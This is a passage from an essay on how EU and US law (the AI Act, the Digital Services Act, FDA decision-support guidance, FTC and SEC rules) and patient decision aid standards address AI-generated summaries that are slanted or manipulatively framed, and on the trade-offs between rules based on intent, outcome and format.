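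Awareness is also a modest goal, since the trials of warnings suggest that people who know about a bias often can't correct for it. Article 14 will achieve more if the technical standards turn it into design requirements, such as testing whether overseers catch wrong outputs. The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty, so companies now have to take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

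### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. One example in the article is making some choices more prominent when asking users to decide. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmark misled users about whether accounts were verified.

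Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 25 doesn't require significant harm. But it applies only to platforms that publish users' content, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it doesn't cover a hospital's record system. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Under a separate duty, very large search engines must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, which could include slanted AI summaries. The 2026 amendments put the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcing the AI Act against companies that build AI into very large platforms and search engines.

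The planned Digital Fairness Act would update consumer law on manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. The Commission held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could become law.

### When American regulators treat decision support as a medical device

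In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, many of which need its review before sale. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, exempt software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
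3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that gives recommendations to patients does not qualify for the exemption. A tool that wrote the heart patient's summary from a cardiologist's report might qualify, but one that analysed the heart scan itself would be a device.

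The FDA discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion and defines it to include failing to act because no prompt appeared. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption because people in a hurry have no time to check its output. For other software, the FDA recommends describing the data and methods in plain language and pointing out missing information.

These recommendations make an output easier to check, but a summary could follow most of them and still be slanted. The FDA advises developers to put the most relevant information first, which would discourage opening with the heart patient's outdated 12 percent. But it gives no advice on whether to report deaths or survivors, or on which treatment to present as the starting point, and its guidance isn't binding.

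### One recommendation or several

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a medical device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. The agency reasoned that a single answer may cause automation bias, according to NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*. The law firm Frier Levitt reports a common complaint that this forced developers to invent choices where clinical guidelines supported only one. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that weren't in the statute.

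The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. Software that issues a specific directive still fails the third criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency also dropped a statement that risk scores always fail the third criterion. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease can now avoid review, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. Another FDA example, a tool that estimates the risk of dying after a lung transplant, closely resembles the heart patient's surgical risk score.

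Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA can withdraw this leniency at any time and that it made the changes without asking for public comment. They welcome some of the changes but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores without proper validation could harm patients.

The old rule had a sensible aim, but a list of options can still influence a doctor's choice. The exemption has always allowed ranked lists, and a doctor may treat the top option as the recommendation. A developer could also add poor alternatives as decoys to make the favoured option look better. Trials that showed people the evidence on several options have had mixed results. The new rule, however, leaves developers to judge, at least initially, whether only one option is appropriate. A developer with a financial interest in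 a treatment has an incentive to decide that it is the only appropriate option.

The rules may change again. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper has since received hundreds of comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's framework accounts for how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. A framework that accounts only for incorrect outputs could overlook the harm from outputs that are correct but slanted.

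### Consumer protection and conflicts of interest in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, whether or not they involve AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Even a literally true statement can be deceptive if it gives a misleading overall impression. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

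In 2022, the FTC accused the financial website Credit Karma of telling people that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards, although lenders turned down almost a third of those who applied. The company had tested different wordings and found that this one attracted more clicks than telling people they had "excellent odds". It agreed to pay $3 million. The case shows that the FTC can act on wording optimised for clicks, but this wording was allegedly false, and it is easier to prove that a claim is false than that accurate information is slanted.

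The slanted loan summary would be a harder case. The FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial, so the €1,530 would be less of an obstacle than under the AI Act. But the bank would argue that borrowers could have avoided the harm by reading to the last line.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, proposed a stricter approach in 2023. Firms that used predictive technology with investors would have had to look for conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, which fits the evidence that a vague notice about a conflict does little. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets, and that firms might abandon useful tools. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Older duties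 to act in the client's best interest remain, but they concern the advice a firm gives and don't specifically require it to examine what its software optimises for.

### Standards for patient decision aids

The most detailed rules on balanced presentation come from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, which researchers, clinicians and patient representatives first published in 2006. The original checklist calls for figures with the same denominator and time period, and for both survival and death rates. Later minimum standards require an aid to present the positive and negative features of each option in equal detail and to list its funding sources.

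Neither summary of the heart patient's record would meet the checklist's requirements. Both use consistent denominators and time periods, but one gives only deaths and the other only survivors. The first also says that choosing surgery means giving up the tablets, but not that choosing the tablets means giving up a better chance of surviving five years. The table in the previous section would meet the checklist's requirements for numbers.

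The standards are voluntary in most places. Washington State uses criteria based on them to certify decision aids, and doctors who use a certified aid get stronger legal protection if a patient later claims they didn't give informed consent. No certifying body appears to have applied the standards to an AI-generated record summary. They cover material for patients, and a certifier usually reviews a fixed leaflet, video or website before anyone uses it. For generated summaries, a certifier could at most approve a template and check a sample of outputs.

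### Intent, outcome or format

Rules that depend on intent target the clearest wrongdoing and don't punish honest mistakes. Prosecutors may find evidence of intent in contracts, emails or the instructions to a model, so they don't need to measure how an output affected anyone. In the Practice Fusion case, it was enough that the company had taken money to promote a drug. But these rules don't cover slants that a system learned without anyone asking for them. They can also discourage testing, since a company that never looks for a slant has less knowledge that can be used against it. The SEC's proposal would have avoided this problem by requiring firms to look for conflicts regardless of intent.

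A rule on outcomes covers a harmful slant however it arose and lets designers choose how to prevent it. But violations are hard to prove, because a trial may need hundreds of doctors and still not show which version is right. Authorities may also lack enough evidence until many people have used a system. Either intent or effect satisfies the AI Act's test for distortion, but the Act always requires actual or likely significant harm.

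Format rules are the easiest to enforce. An inspector can see from a single output whether it gives both survival and death rates, before the system has harmed anyone and without asking why the designer chose the wording. But whoever writes the rule has to predict which formats help, and a format that works in one setting may fail in another. Companies can also comply and slant some other part of the output. This matters less for loans, where requiring the total cost to appear beside the monthly payment would fix most of the problem in the example. A treatment can have dozens of relevant outcomes, and even if a company had to present each one in a balanced way, it could still choose which ones to include.
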